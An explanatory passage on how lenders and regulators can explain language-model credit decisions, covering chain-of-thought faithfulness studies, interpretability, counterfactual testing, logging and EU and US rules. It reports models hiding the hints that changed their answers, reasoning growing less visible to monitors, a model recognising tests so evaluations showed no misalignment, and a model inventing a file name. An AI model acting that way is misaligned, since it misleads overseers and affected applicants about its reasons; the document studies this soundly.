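A large language model has no fixed list of facts that a lender could remove one at a time, as it can when testing a three-input model. The model writes text by calculating how likely each possible next token (a word or word fragment) is, choosing one, and repeating. If the lender gives it the applicant's letter, bank statements and credit file and asks it to recommend approval or refusal, anything in those documents could affect the recommendation, including her choice of words.

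The associations mostly had classifiers and robots in mind, but their commitments also cover this system. The lender can ask the model why it recommended refusal and will get a fluent reply. It can also read the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer, or ask specialists to analyse the computation inside the model. The lender needs to know how often each of these explanations matches what the model did.

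### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the true causes of a language model's answer, so they plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight models, which are models whose weights the developers have released. The test has four steps:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor favours option C.
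3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches from B to C after reading about the professor, but its text argues for C only from chemistry, the text omits what changed the answer. In the ACM's terms, this is a rationalisation, even if the chemistry sounds convincing.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young, they added biasing features to the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features systematically shifted the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them.

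The test can show that a text left something out, but not that it is complete, because a model's text may mention the professor and omit some other influence that nobody planted. Young also ran each version of a question only once, so a few of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

### The model's own account of its answer

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. For example, "I recommended refusal because of the missed payment" is a likely sentence in a conversation about a refused loan, whether or not the missed payment affected the recommendation.

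A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined the reasoning and final answers separately in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. The final answer mentioned the hint in only 33% of them. In another 55%, the reasoning mentioned it but the answer didn't, and in the remaining 12% neither did. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed hints 819 times and never mentioned one in its final answers.

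The models may have omitted the hint because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and didn't ask them to justify it. Young also detected mentions by searching for keywords, some of which ("consistent", "evaluation") can appear in reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. Still, someone who saw only the final answers would have missed the hint two times in three.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanations help predict its other answers. A second model predicts how the first will answer related questions, once with the first model's explanation of an earlier answer and once without it. The explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For the best models, they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

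Both findings can be true, because an explanation can describe a rule that a model usually follows and still omit what decided a particular case. Suppose the lender's model normally recommends refusing people with high debt. The explanation "because of your debt" will then help someone predict its other recommendations, even if an apologetic phrase in this applicant's letter decided this one. That is good enough for a developer who wants to know roughly how the model behaves, but not for an applicant who wants to know the reason for one decision.

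Self-explanations may improve. In October 2025, Anthropic reported some evidence in its interpretability series, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that language models can introspect on their internal states. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The training carried over to kinds of prompt it hadn't included. Training the same models to write open-ended explanations, the kind an applicant would want, gave mixed results.

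### The reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for what the model writes next, so this reasoning, unlike an explanation written afterwards, can influence the answer.

A model's written reasoning can be a rationalisation if the answer was in effect settled before the reasoning ended. Young cites experiments by Boppana and colleagues (2026), who measured activity inside models and found that the answer is often settled early, after which the model goes on producing reasoning that doesn't affect it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, or inserted mistakes into it, to see whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

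In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave the hint test to two reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a long chain of thought doesn't assure a lender that the reasoning is faithful. Training that rewarded correct results raised the acknowledgement rates modestly before they levelled off.

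Young's own tests used the same six kinds of hint and gave higher rates. The table shows half of his models.

| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint, by one AI judge | Same, by keyword search and then a panel of judges | Hint in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 23.7% |
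| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 19.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 32.6% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in 2025 and 75% in 2026, but its reasoning didn't necessarily become more faithful, because Young worded the hints more explicitly, accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and may have tested an updated version of the model.

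A model's faithfulness score depends nearly as much on the judging method as on the model. Qwen3.5-27B scores 68% or 99% on the same texts, depending on the method. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Reasoning that mentions the professor, appears to set his opinion aside and then gives his answer anyway will pass the keyword search but may well fail with the judge. For hints of this kind, the keyword search gives 97% and the judge 54%. A supplier who quotes a "faithfulness rate" for a model should therefore have to explain how it judged faithfulness.

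DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the most faithful reasoning of the 12 models, but the last column shows that almost none of it appeared in its final answers. A lender that stores only this model's final answers loses the reasoning, which is the more useful record.

The rates also depend on the kind of hint. By the judge's count, the models' reasoning acknowledged 79% of the hints that came from a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% of those claiming that the model had given the same answer before. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but less than 2% of helpful ones. A postcode or an awkward sentence in a loan application looks much more like an ordinary clue than like a stolen answer key, so the lower rates are probably the better guide for lending.

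Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes answers that rest on a plainly illogical step presented as sound. When the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet its own reasoning to grade in a separate chat, it flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one, and in 40 where they hadn't. A lender could use a model to screen reasoning for such errors, but people would have to review many false alarms.

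The written reasoning of large language models may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Safety researchers said in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expects written reasoning to become harder to use for monitoring as models become more intelligent. A lender that upgrades its model could get better recommendations but a less informative record of how the model reached them.

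### Features and circuits inside the model

If the text is unreliable, the obvious alternative is to look at the computation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers don't understand how their own models work, and that this alarm is justified. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how models work by breaking a network into parts that people can understand and working out how the parts interact.

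The natural parts to start with are the network's units, or neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of a layer as a combination of "features". The usual form is

a(i) = max(0, x · e(i) + c(i))

x̂ = b + Σ a(i) × u(i)

Here x is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token, and a(i) is the strength of feature i. The vector e(i) is the pattern the feature responds to, c(i) sets how strong the pattern has to be, and u(i) is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction, x̂. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping nearly all the a(i) at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature, for example "refusal".

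Circuit tracing follows which features activate which others as a model produces a single answer. Researchers first replace parts of the model with transcoders, a variant of the autoencoder that reproduces a part's output from its input. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) does this for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In the transcoders for the part of GPT-2 that determines which earlier words to draw on, only about 10 to 20 features are active for each token, few enough for a person to read.

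Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used features to explain an odd behaviour of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting the user would use the answer to do harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

A language model uses "attention" to select which earlier parts of the text to draw on. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, and takes more information from the positions that score highest. Goel and colleagues found that harm-detection features in the keys interacted with refusal features in the queries and lowered the score of the correct option. The parts of the model that normally pick out the right answer therefore took less information from it.

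They tested this account by subtracting a single refusal feature from the model's activity. The harmful sentence had reduced the number of correct answers from 129 to 62, and the subtraction raised it to 120, bringing accuracy back up to 93%. That feature therefore explains most of the drop, but not the remaining nine questions.

This is much stronger evidence than a fluent paragraph from the model, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answers changed with it. But the explanation covers one behaviour of one model on short questions with the same structure, whereas a loan file runs to many pages and has no matching set of 129 near-copies. Anthropic also asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

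*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's longer study of the same model, reports that circuit tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Even the successful cases captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. A lender using this method couldn't promise every applicant an explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody deliberately put into a model. They gave an AI agent a conversation and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the target model's behaviour. The agent could use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activity, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

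The tools' output usually described both the concept and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, and its output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This is like telling an applicant that the model represented "missed payment" and "refusal" at about the same time, without telling her whether the missed payment led to the refusal.

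The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four teams then investigated it with methods that included sparse autoencoders. Such narrow training may leave unusually clear traces, so success there may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also let the agent read the model's activity but not alter it, which ruled out the kind of intervention that made the harm-pressure case convincing. This restriction was reasonable, because an agent that could intervene could have found the right answer by experiment. Their result is evidence against explaining a decision by reading a model's internals, but it does not show what intervening can do.

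### How the laboratories changed course

The largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking full explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers pick a concrete safety problem and measure whether a method helps with it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasons. The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and given that research lower priority (*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*).

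Nanda and colleagues give an example of what partial understanding can achieve. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the internal pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda and colleagues say this repaired a broken evaluation without requiring a complete explanation of any single answer.

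Anthropic's own team changed direction in a similar way. Lindsey writes that its main aim used to be to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. After a cybersecurity incident, for example, investigators want to know which part of the context led to the model's actions.

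Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, still call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, but Anthropic has added others. One is the "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), also in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of it that more reliably finds the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

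Researchers also disagree about whether the field has been studying the right parts of a model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably, so learned features may be unnecessary. They work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

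In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) makes the more basic criticism that current methods rarely connect understanding to action. He wants domain experts to be able to question a model, get an answer in their own terms and order a correction. A loan officer would need this, but Barez presents it as a research agenda. A lender that rents its model usually can't use current methods at all.

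### What a deployer can truthfully say about one decision

A deployer can test a large language model from the outside, as with a credit model, by editing the input and running the model again. This is the most dependable method available to deployers. Karvonen and colleagues have automated it with an AI investigator that proposes possible causes of a behaviour, runs 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts, and collects 30 responses to each version.

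In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B stated that a call to a random-number function, randomNum(10, 2), returns values from 2 to 9, though the code returns 2 to 11. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model got it wrong in 1 of 30. The misleading names caused the error, and anyone with access to the model can confirm this without trusting anyone's account of its reasoning.

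Testing a language model requires repeated runs because the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the lender's model recommends refusing the applicant in 28 of 30 runs, but in only 4 of 30 after the lender removes the missed payment from her file. That difference is far too large to be chance. With this few runs, a difference of 15 percentage points could easily be chance, and Karvonen and colleagues treat a difference that small as no change. If the model recommends refusal in only 17 of 30 runs on the original file, her refusal was close to a coin toss. The lender should then reconsider the decision, because any reason it gave her would hide the role of chance.

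If the applicant's letter apologises for the missed payment, the lender has to remove the apology too, or the model can still infer that a payment was missed. The lender should also check that an irrelevant edit, such as a more polite opening line, does not change the answer. Edits can test only causes that someone has thought of.

With those precautions, the lender can support some statements to the applicant and not others:

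| Statement | Can the lender support it? |
|---|---|
| "A language model read these documents and recommended refusal." | Yes, from its records |
| "Without the missed payment, the model would usually have recommended approval." | Yes, if it reran the same version of the model with the same instructions |
| "The missed payment was the reason." | No. Removing something else might also have changed the result |
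| "This is the reasoning the model wrote before its recommendation." | Yes, if the lender adds that the text may omit things that influenced the result |
| "The model refused you for the reasons it gives here." | No, unless the lender has tested those reasons by editing the file |
| "Your nationality played no part." | Not because the reasoning doesn't mention it. The lender can report that changing it made no measurable difference in a stated number of runs |

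Cost is not a major obstacle. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost about $1 to $2 with a leading model as the investigator, and a cheaper model produced successful ones for less than a tenth of that. Since the evidence comes from rerunning the model under study, a weaker investigator may miss causes but can't make a false one pass the test. The investigators' written summaries are less reliable than the experiments. The researchers say that many are probably wrong in part or miss something important, so a letter to the applicant should report the experiment's result and omit the investigator's explanation.

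An agent, which takes a series of actions instead of giving one answer, is harder to rerun. The lender's agent might look up a credit file, email an employer and then close the application, with each action depending on the result of the one before. If the lender has logged the actions, it can tell the applicant what the agent did. To find out why the agent closed her application, the lender has to restore the agent's full input at that point, including its instructions, and rerun that step, changing one thing at a time.

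The instructions are worth varying first. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model invented a file name when it called a software tool because a line in the deployer's standing instructions forbade any text in the reply besides the tool call. Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. An applicant would never have found this cause by correcting her own records, because it was in the deployer's instructions.

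## Preparing evidence for regulators and investigators

Loan applicants have to take most of what a lender tells them on trust, but supervisors, certifiers and accident investigators can ask for records and check them. A supervisor wants to know whether the lender understands and controls its models in general. A certifier checks one version of one system against a list of requirements, and an investigator traces how a single application came to be refused. One file can serve all three if the lender assembles it while building the system. If the lender waits, it may overwrite a model that someone later needs to test.

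### What goes in the file

For the loan model, an invented file might include entries like these:

| Part of the file | An entry that a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Personal loans of up to £15,000; not business loans, and not for setting interest rates |
| Data provenance | 60,000 loans made between 2018 and 2023, from the lender's own ledger; 2,400 others left out because the outcome was unknown |
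| Test results by group | For each age band: the number of people, the share refused, and the predicted and actual default rates |
| Known limits | Never tested in a recession; no outcomes for people the lender refused |
| Change history | Version 3 replaced version 2 on 4 January; retrained on newer loans; 1.8% of test decisions changed; name of the person who approved it |
| Logs | A record of each decision, detailed enough for someone to run it again |

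A reviewer could check any of these entries, for example by counting the loans or rerunning the comparison between versions 2 and 3. A sentence such as "we use high-quality, representative data" is too vague to check.

The number of people in each group matters as much as the rates. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of default for 50 young borrowers. Even if that figure is right, chance alone can produce anywhere from one to nine defaults, so an actual rate of 18% would not show that the model treats young people wrongly. With 5,000 borrowers, the actual rate should fall between about 9% and 11%, so 18% would be a serious finding.

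### A log from which someone can replay the decision

Suppose the applicant writes to the lender six months after the refusal and insists that she never missed a payment. By then the lender has retrained the model, and her credit record may have changed too. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator needs these fields:

| Field | Entry for this refusal | What the investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
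| Identifiers and time | Application and decision numbers; 3 March, 14:02 | Which file, decision and letter belong together |
| Raw records and their source | Account number and due date of the missed payment; when the lender retrieved the record | What happened to that payment |
| Version of the code that prepares the inputs | "Recent" means within 12 months | Whether the payment counted as recent under the rules of the day |
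| Inputs as the model received them | Debt yes, missed payment yes, short employment yes | Whether anything changed on the way to the model |
| Model version and fingerprint | Version 3, with a code calculated from the file | Whether the stored model is the one that ran |
| Output | 45% | Whether a rerun gives the same answer |
| Rules in force | Decline above 20% | Whether the lender applied its own cut-off |
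| Human review | The officer's name, what the screen showed and what the officer did | Whether anyone had a chance to notice the mistake |
| Decision and explanation | Declined; the full letter, with the method and settings behind its reasons | Whether the reasons in the letter were true |
| Later events | Complaints, corrections and new decisions | What the lender knew, and when |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The investigator calculates it for the stored model and compares the result with the one in the log. She then rebuilds the three facts from the raw records, runs the model and gets 45%, so the software worked as intended. But when she traces the payment by its account number and due date, she finds that it arrived on time and that a clerk entered it against another account. She removes the missed payment,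 runs the model again and gets 15%, so the lender would have approved the loan.

If the log had contained only "missed payment: yes", the replay would have matched and the mistake would have stayed hidden. Many logs stop at the model's inputs because those are what engineers need to debug the model, but an investigator also needs the records the inputs came from.

For a language model, the inputs include every document it processed, the deployer's standing instructions, the results of any tools it used and the settings that control randomness. The log also has to include the original output, because a rerun may not reproduce it. The staff who run the model shouldn't be able to edit past entries, only add corrections.

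### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a lender in the European Union will need much of this file by law. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, restates that the purpose of this documentation is to demonstrate that the system complies and to give authorities the information they need to assess compliance, "in a clear and comprehensive form".

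Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. They include the system's intended purpose, its general logic and main design choices, where the training data came from and how the developers selected and cleaned it, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider also has to describe the system's limitations, its accuracy for the groups it is meant to be used on, and the changes made over its lifetime. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the European Commission has to produce.

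Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to reveal risky situations and to let the provider and deployer monitor it. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For a loan model, the lender has to work out the fields itself, at least until the draft European standard on logging is finished. Other articles require logs to be kept for at least six months, which is exactly when the applicant in the example complained. Financial institutions have to keep them with the records that financial law requires, which can mean keeping them longer. It is sensible to keep logs for as long as someone can still challenge the decision.

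Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions for use that cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks, how people should oversee it, and how to collect and read its logs. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical means the system has of explaining its output.

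All of this is for deployers. The loan officer should be able to learn from the instructions what 45% means and when to doubt it. A lender that built its own model would in effect be writing the instructions for itself. The article gives the applicant no right to see them. The applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, which the next section covers.

Providers of credit models assess their own systems before lenders use them. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may need an outside certifier. The first outsider to read a lender's documentation may therefore be an official investigating a complaint. For banks, that official will usually work for the financial supervisor because, according to the law firm Cooley, national authorities keep the main responsibility for financial institutions. A body that protects fundamental rights, such as an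 equality commission, can obtain the documents through the supervising authority.

Testing for discrimination is difficult because a lender usually doesn't record its applicants' ethnic origin or health. The amended Act lets providers and deployers process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but doesn't oblige them to. They have to try other data first, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outside reviewer may therefore be unable to repeat the test. The lender should keep the test code, the size of each group and the results, along with the required record of its reasons for using the data.

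#### Systems built on someone else's model

A lender that turns a general chatbot into a credit assessor becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to write the technical documentation, though it may know very little about how the chatbot was trained. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender should check the terms of use for this restriction before it builds anything, because if the restriction is there, the lender would still have a provider's duties without the help it needs to meet them.

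#### The new dates

These duties were to apply to credit models from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including credit, hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

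Systems already on the market by the relevant date don't have to meet the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

This exemption gives lenders a reason to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible. But lenders retrain credit models regularly, and the exemption's recital refers to a "significant change to the design" without mentioning retraining. A lender relying on the exemption will need a good change history to show that it still qualifies. Starting the file now would be safer, since a model's data and early test results are much harder to document years later.

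### What bank supervisors expect

Banks had rules about models long before the AI Act. Supervisors use the term "model risk" for the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is faulty or misused. The main US text from 2011 was a guidance letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

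The new guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers the loan network from the earlier sections but not a language model that reads the same applicant's bank statements, even though the language model is much harder to explain. The bank has to decide what controls such a system needs.

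For models within its scope, the guidance describes three kinds of check:

- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, data and assumptions make sense. Where theory is of little help, a bank can use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how the predictions compare with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

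The people who do this should know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to do it honestly, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The guidance calls this "effective challenge". A loan officer who suspects that the missed-payment rule is wrong but can't get anyone to investigate would not meet this standard.

The guidance also covers models bought from vendors. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, but still expects the bank to understand the model's design and performance and to have someone validate it. A bank can do much of this by running the model on its own past loans.

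American regulators have withdrawn two older documents that dealt more directly with these problems. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) includes a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models among the texts withdrawn, along with a handbook on model risk whose 2021 edition had added material on AI. Supervisors therefore offer less guidance on explaining a credit model than they did a year ago, although separate laws still require lenders to give applicants reasons for a refusal.

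Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) wrote *Managing explanations* for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. They found that only a few national authorities had specific guidance on model risk, and most of that guidance didn't mention explainability. Many of the requirements still depend on it, because a board has to understand a model to challenge it, and someone has to know the model's logic to document it. Complex AI models would therefore have difficulty meeting even the rules that don't mention explainability.

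They would let a bank use a complex model with limited explainability if it performs better and the bank adds adequate safeguards. They are stricter about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. For these, supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of risk, or set a floor below which the calculated capital may not fall. A floor limits the damage from an error that nobody has found or understood.

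Trading explainability for performance needs more scrutiny in loan decisions. In Erickson and colleagues' tests on credit data, a readable model came very close to the best ones, so a supervisor should ask for evidence that a less explainable model performs better on the bank's own data before accepting it. A floor also protects the bank, not the applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that fits the applicant's case better. It suggests that insurers consider a simpler model where the risk is high or the explanation tools are limited.

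### Testing results or asking for explanations

Some researchers think regulators should rely on test results and stop asking for explanations of opaque models. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued this for medicine in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. They said that post-hoc explanations give doctors and patients little real understanding, and that regulators should focus on whether a system is safe and effective, using evidence such as clinical trials. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work.

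The tests of explanation methods described earlier support this view. A regulator who relied on SHAP explanations might approve the cancer classifier that Bordt and colleagues trained on random labels.

A clinical trial, however, records what happens to patients with and without the drug, while a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The loan model predicts that 40% of borrowers with high debt and a missed payment will default, so the lender refuses all of them and can't tell from its records whether the true figure is 40% or 15%. To find out, it could approve 100 such applicants at random. If the model is right, roughly 30 to 50 of them will default; if the true figure is 15%, probably 8 to 22 will. This is the closest thing to a clinical trial that a lender can run. Few lenders would volunteer for a test that could mean about 40 bad loans, but a supervisor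 who wants to rely on outcomes should ask for something like it.

Results also arrive late. A five-year loan can take five years to go wrong, and by then the economy may have changed. Reading the model can reveal some problems sooner. In the earlier example, the model's curve for missed payments reflects the credit agency's practice of deleting old records. Such a model will pass every test on past data and fail when the agency changes its policy.

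Average results also don't help the applicant whose payment was recorded wrongly, because one case among thousands won't noticeably change the default rate. She still needs an explanation to find the mistake.

A supervisor should therefore decide whether to allow a model based mainly on its results, and use explanations to find out what else to test. If an explanation suggests that short employment is standing in for age, for instance, the supervisor can compare refusal rates by age. A reassuring explanation shouldn't excuse the lender from testing, because it may not accurately describe how the model works. For a single refusal, testing and explaining are largely the same task. Rerunning the model without the missed payment is a test, and its result is also the explanation the applicant needs.

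### What a reviewer can conclude from limited access

Reviewers often can't run the system and see only what the company gives them. Three recent reviews of Anthropic by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, show how much this matters. The reviews concern far larger risks than a refused loan, but the problem of access is the same.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report as evidence. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards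 or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Even this limited access changed what Jurkovic and colleagues could conclude. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But even a frank document can't show whether its writers overlooked something. A reviewer who has only the document can judge whether the argument is coherent and where it is weak, but has to take the underlying facts on trust.

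METR had much more access for its next two reviews, both published on 5 November. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

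The reviewers had more access and learned more in November than in October, but outsiders could check less of what they learned. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text of the November review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. In October, the company could have blocked the whole review but made no cuts.

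METR handled this reasonably well. It secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anyone who commissions an audit of a loan model could ask for the same terms. The published audit should state what the auditor saw, whether she could run the model on cases she chose, and who could change the text before publication. Without that information, readers can't tell whether "an independent auditor reviewed our model" means a week of testing or an afternoon of reading.

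Most people who depend on a large AI model have no private access and must rely on what its developer publishes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on 100 indicators of such disclosure. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, and the use and effects of their models.

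Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM added indicators, made several of the old ones more demanding and scored some companies for the first time, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. The index measures only what a company has made public, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or easy to explain. The gaps still matter to a lender, because Annex IV requires a provider to document where its training data came from. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do. A lender that plans to build on another company's model should get the contract to require the missing information and access for testing, while it can still choose a different supplier.

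## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The regulator's file may run to hundreds of pages, but a declined loan applicant usually gets a letter. In Europe, she can ask for an explanation, and what the lender must tell her depends partly on whether a person had a real say in the decision. In the United States, the lender must give its reasons or at least tell her that she can ask for them.

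### A refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU two relevant rights. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can still make such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract or the applicant has explicitly consented. The lender must then at least let the applicant have a person intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, part of the regulation's introduction.

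The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

D&B told CK that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. It would not disclose more because it considered the rest a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that D&B had not explained enough. D&B sent CK nothing further, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had explained enough. CK went to court again, and an expert appointed by the second court thought that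 D&B should disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check the result.

The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, but it left the Vienna court to decide whether that was enough for CK. This kind of explanation is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

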